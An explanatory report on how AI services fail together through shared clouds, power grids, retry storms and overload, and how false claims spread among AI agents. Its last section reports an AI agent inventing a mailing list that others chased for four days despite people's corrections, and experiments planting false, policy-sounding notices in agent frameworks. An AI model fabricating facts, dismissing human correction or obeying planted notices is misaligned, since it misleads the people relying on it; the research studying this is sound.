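Suppose an employee opens a chatbot in a web browser. The browser looks up the service's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The connection may then pass through a content delivery network, run by a company such as Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites. A login system checks who the employee is. The request then goes to a model in a data centre, often one owned by a cloud company, and the data centre needs electricity. The employee gets an answer only if all five layers work.

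If a chatbot depends on five layers that each fail independently 0.1 per cent of the time, it is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. A customer who pays for a rival chatbot as a backup might expect both to be down together for only about 13 minutes a year, which would be correct if the rival had five separate layers of the same quality. If the two chatbots share three layers, they are down together for about 26 hours a year, almost all of it from common-cause failures in the shared layers.

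Some customers' services stay available when a supplier fails. In February 2017, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) operator entered a wrong value in a command and removed too many servers from S3, its storage service, in Northern Virginia. Many customers' applications failed, but Netflix stayed available. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek (2026) attributes this to a design meant to tolerate the loss of components.

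### Faults in clouds and networks

A longer AWS failure in October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT. According to Tauschek, the fault began in the automated system that kept DNS records for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Two processes ran in an unlucky order and left the record for the database's address in one region empty, so programs could not find the database. Other AWS services needed it, so the failure spread to those that start new servers, balance network traffic and check identities. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, partly because backlogs remained after the database recovered.

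The failure cascaded within AWS, but it was a common cause of the problems at ChatGPT, Slack, Snapchat and other products.

Some AI services share infrastructure that customers can't easily see. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update to all its regions within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. One of Cloudflare's storage products relied on an outside supplier that failed in the same incident. Several Cloudflare services were impaired for nearly two and a half hours, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. A business that used Google for one task and Cloudflare for another could have lost both without knowing they were connected.

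Placing servers on different continents can protect a service from a flood in one city, but not from a faulty file sent to all of them. In November 2025, a change to a Cloudflare database doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare's systems sent the file throughout its network, where it caused the software that handles traffic to fail. The main disruption lasted just over three hours.

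### One internal service, several products

Products from the same company can also share internal services. On 25 July 2026, ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's API all returned errors because of a problem with one such service. According to OpenAI's incident report (OpenAI, 2026), engineers had released a configuration that was incompatible with the running version of the service. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins and other functions that needed the data failed.

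Engineers restored the old configuration after 51 minutes. They also tried to block the faulty one from returning, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system. An automated process reinstalled the faulty configuration about an hour and a half later, which caused another 34 minutes of errors.

The OpenAI fault, unlike those that Anthropic traced in April 2026, was in a layer beneath the company's applications, and the API also depended on that layer. A business whose staff used ChatGPT and whose own product used the API could therefore have lost both at once.

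OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 2 June in which ChatGPT logins failed, Codex wrongly rejected requests and some API responses slowed down. In a separate incident in July, errors affected 18 listed components across the same three products. BTW Media reported that OpenAI was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider". OpenAI had not named the provider, so customers couldn't tell whether a rival service depended on it too.

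### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026 three rival services had outages that overlapped. Times are Pacific.

| Service | Began | Ended | Duration | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | 2 h 53 min | An infrastructure issue, not specified |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:07 | 3 h 37 min | An outage at a compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | 2 h 12 min | A routing error |

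The times come from the companies' status pages, and news reports differ on some of them. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that OpenAI resolved its incident at 9:15, while Tauschek gives the equivalent of 9:55. OpenAI had a fix in place by 8:17, but its status page later recorded another period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That figure counts all of OpenAI's incident after 7:43, so it may include time when ChatGPT was mostly working.

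Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini. Outside monitoring showed failures in its API for about half an hour from 7:45, but Google's public record lists no incident.

Many people suspected that a cloud or network company had caused the outages. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that Microsoft's public dashboard showed no broad incident. These statements make a large cloud failure unlikely, but a smaller dependency that no public page covers could still have failed. Status pages can also fail. In 2017, the console AWS used to update its status page depended on S3, AWS's storage service.

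Memphis is a better candidate, at least for two of the three services. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI (also known as SpaceXAI), rents computing capacity to competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic took the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Quartz (2026) reports that the site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month.

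After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) said it was unclear which partners it meant. About a week later, 杨 (Yang) gave a fuller account on a Chinese financial news site in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, drawing partly on reporting by The Information. Yang wrote that construction work had accidentally affected a transmission line and caused the Memphis outage. According to Yang, SpaceX said the failure had taken some Grok models offline and had knock-on effects for customers who rented computing from it, such as Anthropic and Google.

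That account is second-hand, and Anthropic's own explanation mentions only infrastructure. The account does fit the other known facts, though. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so Grok presumably runs in other SpaceX buildings. A fault inside one building would probably not have stopped both services, but a damaged power line could have if it supplied both sites.

Anthropic also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing the Memphis site would have removed only part of its capacity. For example, if a provider can handle 100,000 requests a minute and loses a site that handles 30,000 of them, the other sites can handle 70,000. At a load of 80,000, one request in eight would then fail. At a quieter hour, with a load of 60,000, the same loss might cause no errors. The Claude outage began at 9:23 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were starting work, and Claude's status page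 showed higher error rates, not a complete stop.

Reports disagree about whether Claude or Grok failed first. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but the times it gives put the start of Claude's errors seven minutes before Grok's. Status pages may also record when a company noticed errors rather than when they began. The order matters more if one service's failure caused the other's than if they had a common cause, in which case it hardly matters because both services could have failed after the Memphis site did.

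The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. Its errors began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI attributed them to routing. Users who switched from Claude and Grok may have added to its load, but that would not involve a shared facility. The Memphis fault probably contributed to Claude's outage as well as causing Grok's, and ChatGPT's was probably separate or only indirectly related.

Yang reports that SpaceX's first two data centres in Memphis opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, so the failure of a single device could stop a whole cluster of servers. The company had built the first one in 122 days and planned to add backups later. Its new managers are now installing more backup power and cooling and testing sites more fully before they open, which will probably slow expansion. Electric companies faced a similar choice when deciding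 how much spare equipment to pay for.

### How surprising is an overlap?

Services that fail often will sometimes fail at the same time by chance. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that the 25 July disruption was OpenAI's fourth incident in four days.

The broadest count comes from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a high-signal disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

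Much of that rise may reflect growth in the number of users. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. It received almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady number only from mid-July. Ookla took the median over the whole period, so the quiet months lowered Claude's threshold for a disruption in 2026. If the median were 50 reports a day and an ordinary day in 2026 brought 300, a day could count as a disruption with less than twice the ordinary number. Without Claude, the count for the first quarter of 2026 is 12, which is still at least double the figure for a year earlier but much less than the eightfold rise with Claude included.

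User reports are good evidence that many people noticed a problem on a given day, but much weaker evidence of how long it lasted, what caused it or how many requests failed. People may blame the wrong service, and businesses that use an API may never visit Downdetector. A popular service also attracts more reports for the same fault. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but only 2 of the 51 high-signal days in early 2026.

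The figures don't show how many failures had a shared cause either. One fault that disrupted two services would count as two disruption days, the same as two unrelated faults. However, Ookla cites the AWS failure of 20 October 2025 and a Microsoft Azure failure nine days later as examples of cloud problems that affected AI users.

Ookla counted 39 high-signal days for Claude and two for ChatGPT in the 90 days of the first quarter of 2026. If the two services' high-signal days were unrelated, there was a 68 per cent chance that at least one of ChatGPT's would fall on the same day as one of Claude's. Two AI services having trouble on the same day is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

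Closer timing is stronger evidence of a connection. If two unrelated outages begin at random moments on the same day, the chance that they start within seven minutes of each other is about 1 per cent, and within 80 minutes about 11 per cent. Both chances are higher in practice because heavy load and software changes are more common in working hours. Some close coincidences will also occur among many services over many months. Still, the difference in timing is another reason to connect Claude's outage on 3 September with Grok's more readily than with ChatGPT's.

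### When data centres leave the grid together

A power failure can stop a data centre, so most large ones have batteries and generators. When the grid voltage dips, automatic equipment switches the building to its own power. The servers keep running and users may notice nothing, but the grid loses as much load as a small town uses, or as much as a city uses if many data centres switch at once.

AInauten's *Powering AI is an architecture problem* reports that one surge arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage spikes, failed in Virginia on 10 July 2024, causing about 60 facilities with a combined load of about 1,500 megawatts to drop off the grid together.

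A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026 on the grid run by PJM, the operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for PJM, puts the lost load at about 3,800 megawatts. This was the largest such transfer PJM had seen. Utility Dive reports that demand across PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts.

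The disconnections came in two waves. According to PJM, a mechanical failure caused a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia to trip, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. Losing that much load pushed up the voltage on the grid. The high voltage then caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The waves add up to more than the net fall in demand, possibly because other load rose or returned in between.)

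The initial wave was a common-cause failure because one disturbance reached many buildings whose equipment reacted similarly. The later wave was a cascade driven by rising voltage, like the one in Spain, but it disconnected customers instead of power stations and soon stopped. Each megawatt lost in the initial wave led to the loss of only about 0.37 megawatts in the later one.

POWER Magazine reports that PJM recorded a measurable change in frequency but no effect on the reliability of the main power system. It adds that the burden fell on generators, which had to cut their output quickly because of equipment they didn't control. Each data centre's settings protected it successfully but, like the relay settings in earlier blackouts, took no account of the rest of the grid.

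The usual remedy is a ride-through requirement, a rule that equipment must stay connected during brief disturbances. American regulators had begun work on one for data centres before the July 2026 event. Earlier that month FERC, the federal energy regulator, had told NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft passed its final industry ballot in October, and NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM (2026) says its own proposal, filed on 16 November, aims to keep large computational loads connected during disturbances on transmission lines.

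The ballot draft may not cover many smaller sites that could disconnect together. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that it would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100,000 volts or more. Colossus 1 is six times that size, but the 60 or so facilities that disconnected in 2024 had an average load of only about 25 megawatts. Many sites of that size would fall below the threshold unless the rules treat neighbouring buildings as one load.

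## How overload moves within and between AI services

AI services that share no building or supplier can still affect each other if requests move from a failed service to those still running. Suppose three services each receive 70 requests a minute and can each handle 100. If one stops and failover splits its requests equally between the other two, each of those receives 105. The N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. To meet the same standard, the three services could each normally receive at most 66 requests a minute.

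The split may also be uneven. If all the failed service's customers chose the same backup, that backup receives 140 requests a minute while the other service stays at 70.

An overload of 5 per cent need not spread. If the two remaining services each receive 105 requests a minute, answer 100 and promptly refuse 5, users lose 10 requests in 210. The failure gets worse if overload reduces the number of requests a service can answer. For example, monitoring software might classify slow servers as broken and send their traffic to the rest, which then slow down too. If one of the two services stopped completely, the other would receive all 210 requests a minute.

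### How retries add load

A program that gets an error often sends the same request again. Suppose that every request refused by the two remaining services comes back a minute later. Each service then has the following load:

| Minute | New requests | Retries | Total | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 105 | 5 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 105 | 10 | 115 | 15 |
| 10 | 105 | 45 | 150 | 50 |

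By the tenth minute, each service refuses a third of the attempts it receives, although new requests haven't increased. If programs give up after three retries, the total levels off at about 188 attempts a minute.

Retries can also arrive in waves. Pandey and Singh had 100 agents running in parallel when a provider returned a brief error. All the agents retried at the same fixed interval, so each wave exceeded the provider's rate limit, and 25 per cent of requests failed permanently.

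If refusing a request takes a server almost no work, the overload ends soon after the third service returns. New requests fall to 70 a minute, and the spare capacity clears the retries within a few minutes. Requests that time out are more dangerous, because a server may keep working on a request after the program that sent it has stopped waiting and sent another copy. If programs send every request four times, 70 requests become 280 attempts. The server then spends its time on answers that arrive too late, and this can continue after the third service is back.

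### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Bronson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) call a system vulnerable if it handles its ordinary load well but might not recover from a temporary overload. If clients try each request up to four times, a service that can handle 100 attempts a minute is sure to recover only if new requests stay below 25 a minute, and it is vulnerable between 25 and 100.

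A drop in capacity can start the failure as easily as a rise in demand. In an example from Huang and colleagues' conference slides, a system's capacity drops from 1,000 requests a second to 600 while it is receiving 700. Retries double the load to 1,400, so the system remains overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

Operators accept this vulnerability because it saves money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent results) answers 90 per cent of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

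Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers often had to cut load before the systems could recover. The count shows that the problem is widespread among large operators, but it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs, because the researchers were looking for such cases and sometimes had to guess at the mechanism.

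Retries can keep the software that runs a language model overloaded after a surge in requests has ended. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang and Wang sent requests to a model on a single processor at 60 per cent of its capacity, except for a surge of 107 seconds at 2.7 times capacity. The program sending the requests gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, so if every attempt failed, the normal load would rise to 2.4 times capacity. Service recovered in eight or nine minutes without retries, but with them, none of the requests sent in the 12 minutes after the surge received a complete answer within 14 minutes.

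Cancelling abandoned work did not, on its own, restore service in any run. Only 12 to 38 per cent of the requests sent after the surge got an answer. The wait in the queue had grown to about the time limit, so a typical retry reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced, 79 to 85 per cent of the system's work on reading prompts went to attempts that it later cancelled.

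These settings were harsher than some common defaults. Zhang and Wang report that OpenAI's standard Python software retries twice, and that its 600-second limit applies to each wait for new data, not to the whole answer. Two retries would still bring the load to 1.8 times capacity, but the queue would have to grow much longer before programs gave up.

### Why agents may make it worse

A long-running agent can sustain an overload without any retries. It calls the model many times during a task and resends the conversation so far with each call. In the recorded tasks used in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the median prompt had 25,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 98 per cent of all prompt tokens had already appeared in the previous call. The system keeps its earlier work in a cache and normally processes only the new part.

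The cache can hold only a limited number of open tasks. When there are too many, the system discards some of its earlier work and has to process whole conversations again. This slows every task, so tasks stay open longer and take up cache space needed for the new ones that keep arriving.

Lu and colleagues started an average of 3.3 tasks a minute, then doubled the rate for ten minutes. Before the surge, the system was using only about a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts. In the hour after the surge, useful output was 17 tasks, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. The median wait for an answer to begin rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. The system still completed 80 per cent as many individual calls, so most of the loss probably came from tasks that finished too late or not at all. When the rate rose by only 33 per cent, the system recovered within twenty minutes.

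To find out what kept the failure going, researchers sent a burst of short tasks and stopped them all when the burst ended. Service recovered within two minutes. In an otherwise identical run, they let the burst's tasks finish on their own. The last one finished within 25 minutes, but by then ordinary tasks had piled up. An hour after the burst, more than twice as many ordinary tasks were open as in a run without a burst, even though new ones were arriving at the original rate. This is strong evidence that the backlog of ordinary tasks sustained the overload.

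Neither experiment involved a second provider, so applying their results to failover is an inference. If a service takes over all the traffic of an equally large rival, its load doubles, and a surge of that size did lasting harm to Lu and colleagues' system. In the example of three services, the load on each remaining service rises by 50 per cent, which is between the surge that did lasting harm and the smaller one that didn't.

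Agents that switch providers in the middle of a task could add more work than one would expect from their number, because the new provider has none of the conversation in its cache. Lu and colleagues put the saving from a cached conversation at up to fifty times, so an agent's first call after switching might take up to fifty times as much work to read as it would have at the old provider.

Retries at different layers multiply. If an application makes three attempts and its gateway makes three for each of those, one request can become nine. Failover can help the failing provider because requests sent elsewhere stop adding to its queue, but whether it reduces total harm depends on the backup's spare capacity.

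### Overload inside OpenAI's systems

OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 a routing change sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. Existing safeguards did not prevent the shift. Those servers became overloaded, and many users couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in. Engineers reversed the change about 40 minutes after the trouble began, and service recovered within about a minute. Because the overload ended almost as soon as its cause did, it was a simple overload and not a metastable failure. The routing change could have caused this overload without any rise in total demand.

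In the incident of 2 June 2026, the extra load came from OpenAI's own software. OpenAI (2026) traced it to a new configuration that made an internal service connect repeatedly to a backend system that other services also used. The connections took up shared capacity and slowed communication with those services. Codex depended on one of them to check whether customers had exceeded their usage limits. When that service became unhealthy, Codex rejected customers as if they had sent too many requests. Engineers disabled the configuration and moved traffic elsewhere while the affected systems recovered. The repeated connections resemble a retry storm, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they would have continued without the faulty configuration.

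On 23 July an automatic defence prolonged a disruption to OpenAI's services. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than planned, which cut traffic into and out of one region. ChatGPT, Codex and the API returned errors from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers began moving traffic away from the region about an hour later, and services initially recovered at 11:16.

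The provider's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, then activated in more regions and dropped traffic there. Engineers had to get the protection lifted and the network limits raised, and service didn't fully recover until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered the protection. Redirected or returning traffic may have resembled an attack and set it off, much as heavy load can trip a relay meant to respond to short circuits.

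An older outage looks more like a metastable failure. On 3 and 4 June 2024, surges of traffic from the software that managed database connections took down a database that ChatGPT needed. Restarting the main database server didn't help. OpenAI's engineers eventually blocked all ChatGPT traffic, switched to another copy of the database and let users back gradually. Afterwards they made the software wait longer between attempts to reconnect. The need to block all traffic suggests that the overload was sustaining itself, but OpenAI doesn't describe it that way, and the database may have been too badly damaged to restart.

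### Do users who leave one provider bring down another?

The share of users who would have to move to overload the surviving services depends on the services' relative sizes. In the example of three equal services, the two survivors become overloaded only if more than 86 per cent of the failed service's load moves to them. A much smaller share can overload a small rival. If the failed service normally carried 700 requests a minute and a rival had room for 30 more, about 4 per cent of the failed service's traffic would fill that rival.

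Some customers can easily switch between models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which uses data from the gateway OpenRouter, found that four popular applications each used several models heavily. That finding describes ordinary use, so it doesn't show how much traffic moves during an outage.

The idea that users leaving a failed AI service overload other providers gained attention on 4 June 2024, when Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same morning as ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that both recovered sooner than ChatGPT. DailyAI (2024) reported a 60 per cent jump in searches for alternatives to ChatGPT and inferred that the newcomers must have strained its rivals. The searches show that people were looking for a substitute, but they don't measure how many requests those people then sent to one. DailyAI also indicates that the outage did not affect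 OpenAI's API, so automatic failover by business customers probably contributed little. A problem with OpenAI's database explains ChatGPT's failure but not the other two.

A longer outage on 10 June 2025 affected both ChatGPT and the API and lasted more than ten hours. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to DeepSeek rose by 109 per cent. The article gives only vague sources for these figures and mentions no failure at either rival. If the DeepSeek figure is roughly right, a provider can receive a large surge without going down.

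The outage-tracking site TensorFeed claims to have seen the effect twice in about a month. In one case, Claude's response times reportedly doubled within 40 minutes of an OpenAI outage. Two cases are weak evidence, because response times also rise for other reasons. For the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, ITPro attributes the domino theory to users on X. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and the July incident shows that such an error can overload ChatGPT without an influx of users from other services.

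The best evidence that an influx of users can overload a provider comes from March 2026, when Claude failed on two successive days and no rival's outage explained the demand. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that people were boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. *Anthropic’s Claude hit by second outage in two days amid demand surge* (Business Today, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that its free users had grown by more than 60 per cent since January. Anthropic spoke of "unprecedented demand", and *Claude Surge Triggers Widespread Outage Amid Washington Tensions* reports that the company attributed the first day's outage to a capacity problem.

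That growth built up over days and weeks, whereas failover can move traffic in seconds. Some of the new users may also never have used ChatGPT. Carrier Management (2026) reports that businesses with Claude built into their own systems were unaffected during the first outage, so the shortage was probably in the systems behind Anthropic's own products rather than across all its computing capacity.

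None of these cases shows that one provider's outage caused another's. Establishing that would require minute-by-minute counts of requests and errors at the second provider, ideally showing how many of the new requests came from the first provider's customers. Gateways could supply some of this evidence because they record when they switch traffic and whether the backup responds.

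## How AI systems pass errors to one another

Unlike an overload, an error cascade can run from one AI system to the next while every service stays up and every request succeeds.

### A contact list that never existed

In mid-2025 four AI agents were organising an event in San Francisco. They were part of the AI Village, a public experiment in which each agent has its own computer, email and long-term memory, and all share a group chat. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

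According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 began referring to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. It told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then searched for the list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk.

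Reid and colleagues explain that the agents treated the file's existence as proof that the list was real. The file was empty, but its name repeated o3's claim, and nothing in it showed that Sonnet had created it only because o3 had mentioned a list.

Other information did not spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed a picture for the event to all the other agents, but none used it. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, could not say why some information entered the group's memory and some did not. o3's claim may have spread partly because it came with an instruction to act on it. AI Digest also found that o3 made things up more often than the other agents, so the episode is better evidence of how an error can spread than of how often errors spread.

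### Why repetition makes a claim look better supported

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of three agents judges such claims correctly nine times in ten. If all three check the claim separately and accept it, the odds that it is true are 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). If one agent checks and accepts it and the other two copy that answer, the odds are 9 to 1. The three messages look the same in both cases, so an agent that reads them can't tell how much evidence it has.

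Language models also tend to go along with a majority. Reid and colleagues trace this to training that makes models agreeable to users, and say the tendency gets stronger as more agents repeat a claim. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim can become a false consensus when agents treat one another's agreement as evidence. Storing claims makes this worse. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may save an unverified claim to shared memory or to a document collection that other agents search. The claim can later be retrieved as if it were a source.

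More capable models may not solve the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and hardly ever corrected errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to large models writing more persuasive justifications. But large models also make fewer initial mistakes, so using them could either increase or reduce errors overall.

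Existing tests provide little evidence of how hard it is to undo a false consensus. According to Reid and colleagues, benchmarks measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer under pressure, but not how firmly it then resists correction. In the AI Village, agents lost four days because they resisted correction.

### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of a false claim with mathematics similar to that of epidemics. In each round, every agent reads messages from the agents linked to it and writes its own. The adoption probability sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i asserts the claim or relies on it in round t.

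The passing rate β is the chance that an adopter's message makes a given reader adopt the claim in the next round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, either because something corrected it or because the agent stopped mentioning it. Xie and colleagues assume that each message has its own independent chance of success, which gives

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

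The product over every agent j whose messages agent i reads is the chance that none of those messages succeeds. The part before the plus sign covers agents that keep the claim, and the part after it covers new adopters.

While adoption is still rare, the equation is close to a linear one:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] × s(t)

Here s(t) lists the adoption probabilities of all the agents, and I is the identity matrix. A is a table of links, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. The spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the network multiplies something that keeps circulating through it. If every agent reads every other, ρ(A) is simply the number of others that each one reads. Adoption grows at first if (1 − δ) + βρ(A) is greater than 1, which simplifies to

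βρ(A) > δ

This threshold does the same job as λ = 1 in a branching process.

For five agents that all read one another, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Each agent reads four others, so ρ(A) is 4 and βρ(A) is 1.48, about 59 times δ. Early adoption is multiplied by 0.975 + 1.48, or about 2.5, in each round. If one agent starts with the claim, the full equation gives these probabilities:

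| Round | Agent that started | Each other agent | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 98% | 37% | 49% |
| 2 | 96% | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The average levels off at about 97 per cent, because agents that drop the claim soon pick it up again from the others. Changing the correction rate δ could not prevent the early growth in this group, since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Only a lower passing rate or fewer links would prevent it.

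At these fitted values, the condition is a poor way to tell risky systems from safe ones, because almost any team with two-way communication would count as risky. Even two agents that read only each other have a spectral radius of 1, and 0.37 is still far above 0.025.

The fitted values are also weaker evidence than they look. Xie and colleagues got them by giving one agent a random codeword and counting the agents whose output contained it, over 20 trials of five rounds each. A codeword is neither true nor false, so no agent had a reason to reject it, and δ can hardly measure error correction here. They also fitted two parameters to only four points on a curve, so a close match was easy to get. When they fitted the model to records of simulated attacks, in which false instructions spread during realistic tasks, its typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword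 in the fully connected group.

### Why an error can cross a chain

Suppose five agents work in a line and each reads only the one before it. This network has no loops, so every eigenvalue of A is zero, and so is its spectral radius, ρ(A). The condition βρ(A) > δ therefore can't hold, however high the passing rate. Yet when Xie and colleagues ran the codeword test on such a chain, the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents on average. The fitted passing rate was 0.92.

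The spectral radius describes growth in a network where a claim can keep circulating. In a chain, a claim never returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so it can't keep growing, but it doesn't need to grow to reach the end. If each link has one chance to pass it on, the claim reaches the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, or 72 per cent. The expected number of agents that adopt it is

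1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ ≈ 4.3

At a passing rate of 0.37, the same sum would be only 1.6, and the claim would reach the last agent about 2 per cent of the time. A chain therefore protects its final output only if its agents often do not pass errors on.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use a finite sum of this kind to predict how a workflow will react to an error. They run each task with and without a planted error, measure how much each agent's input and output change, and then add up the effects along every path through the workflow. Across three models, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes in the final output, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This is good evidence that a workflow's response depends on how its individual agents respond and how they are arranged. However, the method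 predicts how much the output changes, which is different from how often the final answer is wrong.

### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested six frameworks, which are software kits for building teams of agents. In each, they planted a false notice about the move of a data source in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. The notice was plausible but out of date. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it.

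| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Average share that adopted the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In a star, workers communicate only through a manager, while in a mesh every agent sees the whole conversation. The notice moved along the chains one step at a time. In the stars it reached the workers once the manager adopted it, and in the meshes it reached everyone within three messages. The teams included reviewing agents, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

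In the star networks, when the researchers gave the notice to a worker instead of the manager, the adoption rate fell from 100 per cent to 16 per cent in CrewAI and 10 per cent in LangGraph.

They also tested corrections at different times. Moving the correction from the second step to the sixth raised the number of "polluted rounds" from 1.0 to 3.9. But this measure counts the erroneous material that agents produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately. The increase therefore doesn't show that late corrections are harder to make.

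Agents normally follow their standing instructions, so the main experiment mostly shows what happens after one agent has committed to a false claim. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the finished work. A bare claim seldom did, although it affected the work in 47 per cent of runs on one set of tasks in MetaGPT. When the researchers worded the claim to sound like company policy, it affected the work in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI.

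Agents in the same frameworks could therefore ignore a bare false claim, but they seldom ignored one that sounded official. They probably ignore honest mistakes at a rate somewhere in between, because an agent tends to state a mistake in the same tone as its correct results. CrewAI and LangGraph both link their agents in a star, but their results differed, so the arrangement of links doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

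### Later agents can also repair mistakes

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that answers contained less false content further down a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of up to three agents on questions from ten fields. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and scored each claim by how poorly reference facts supported it. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

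Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same chains. The later agents may have written more cautiously, removing some unsupported claims but also some correct detail.

The contrast with the six frameworks probably comes from the kind of error. A model can often use its training to recognise a mistake about well-known science, but it has no such way to check where a particular company keeps its data.

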